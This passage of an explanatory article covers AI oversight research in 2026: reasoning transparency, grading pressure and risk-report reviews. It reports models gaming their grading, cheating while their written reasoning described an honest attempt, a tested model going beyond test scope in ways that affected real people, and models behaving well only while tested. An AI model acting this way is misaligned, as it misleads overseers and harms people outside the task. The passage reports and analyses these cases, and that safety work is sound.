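Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The released model, Gemini 4 Argon, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that gave it an incentive to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Anthropic had such a problem too. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's account of its own risks, has a section heading about exposing written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

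Training can lead a model to misdescribe its actions in its written reasoning, even when nobody grades that reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's finding that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, using openly available models. Some runs included a common penalty for differing too much from the original model. The models in those runs still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. This is probably because the original model would have written that way, so honest-sounding text incurred no penalty.

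Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model can, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. So a basic limit of this form of transparency was discovered only after a model was in use.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces a method for working out which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Developers might use a method like this on a run like Google's to find out whether a penalty is teaching concealment before they trust the cleaner text.

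### What developers can now rule out

Current models' behaviour in tests falls well short of a worst-case guarantee. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

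Testers can easily find a failure that occurs in a fifth of runs, so they would not need worst-case training to discover it. The incident is more relevant to a condition of Christiano's 2016 proposal, that mistakes in training and testing should be harmless. The mistakes here were not harmless because the tests allowed internet access, which the institute has since stopped enabling as standard in its cyber tests.

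For failures that testing might miss, developers now publish arguments that the risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that depends on the context. Anthropic concludes that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but for context-dependent misalignment it argues only that the expected harm is low. Context-dependent misalignment is harder to test for, and includes cases where a model behaves well only while it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

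METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. The reviewers included Beth Barnes, who had worked with Christiano on the debate experiments. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

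Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions.

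The argument that models are safe because their abilities are limited stops holding as they improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a different danger, that AI systems might speed up AI research, and this time the reviewers had extensive access to unpublished data. They again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.
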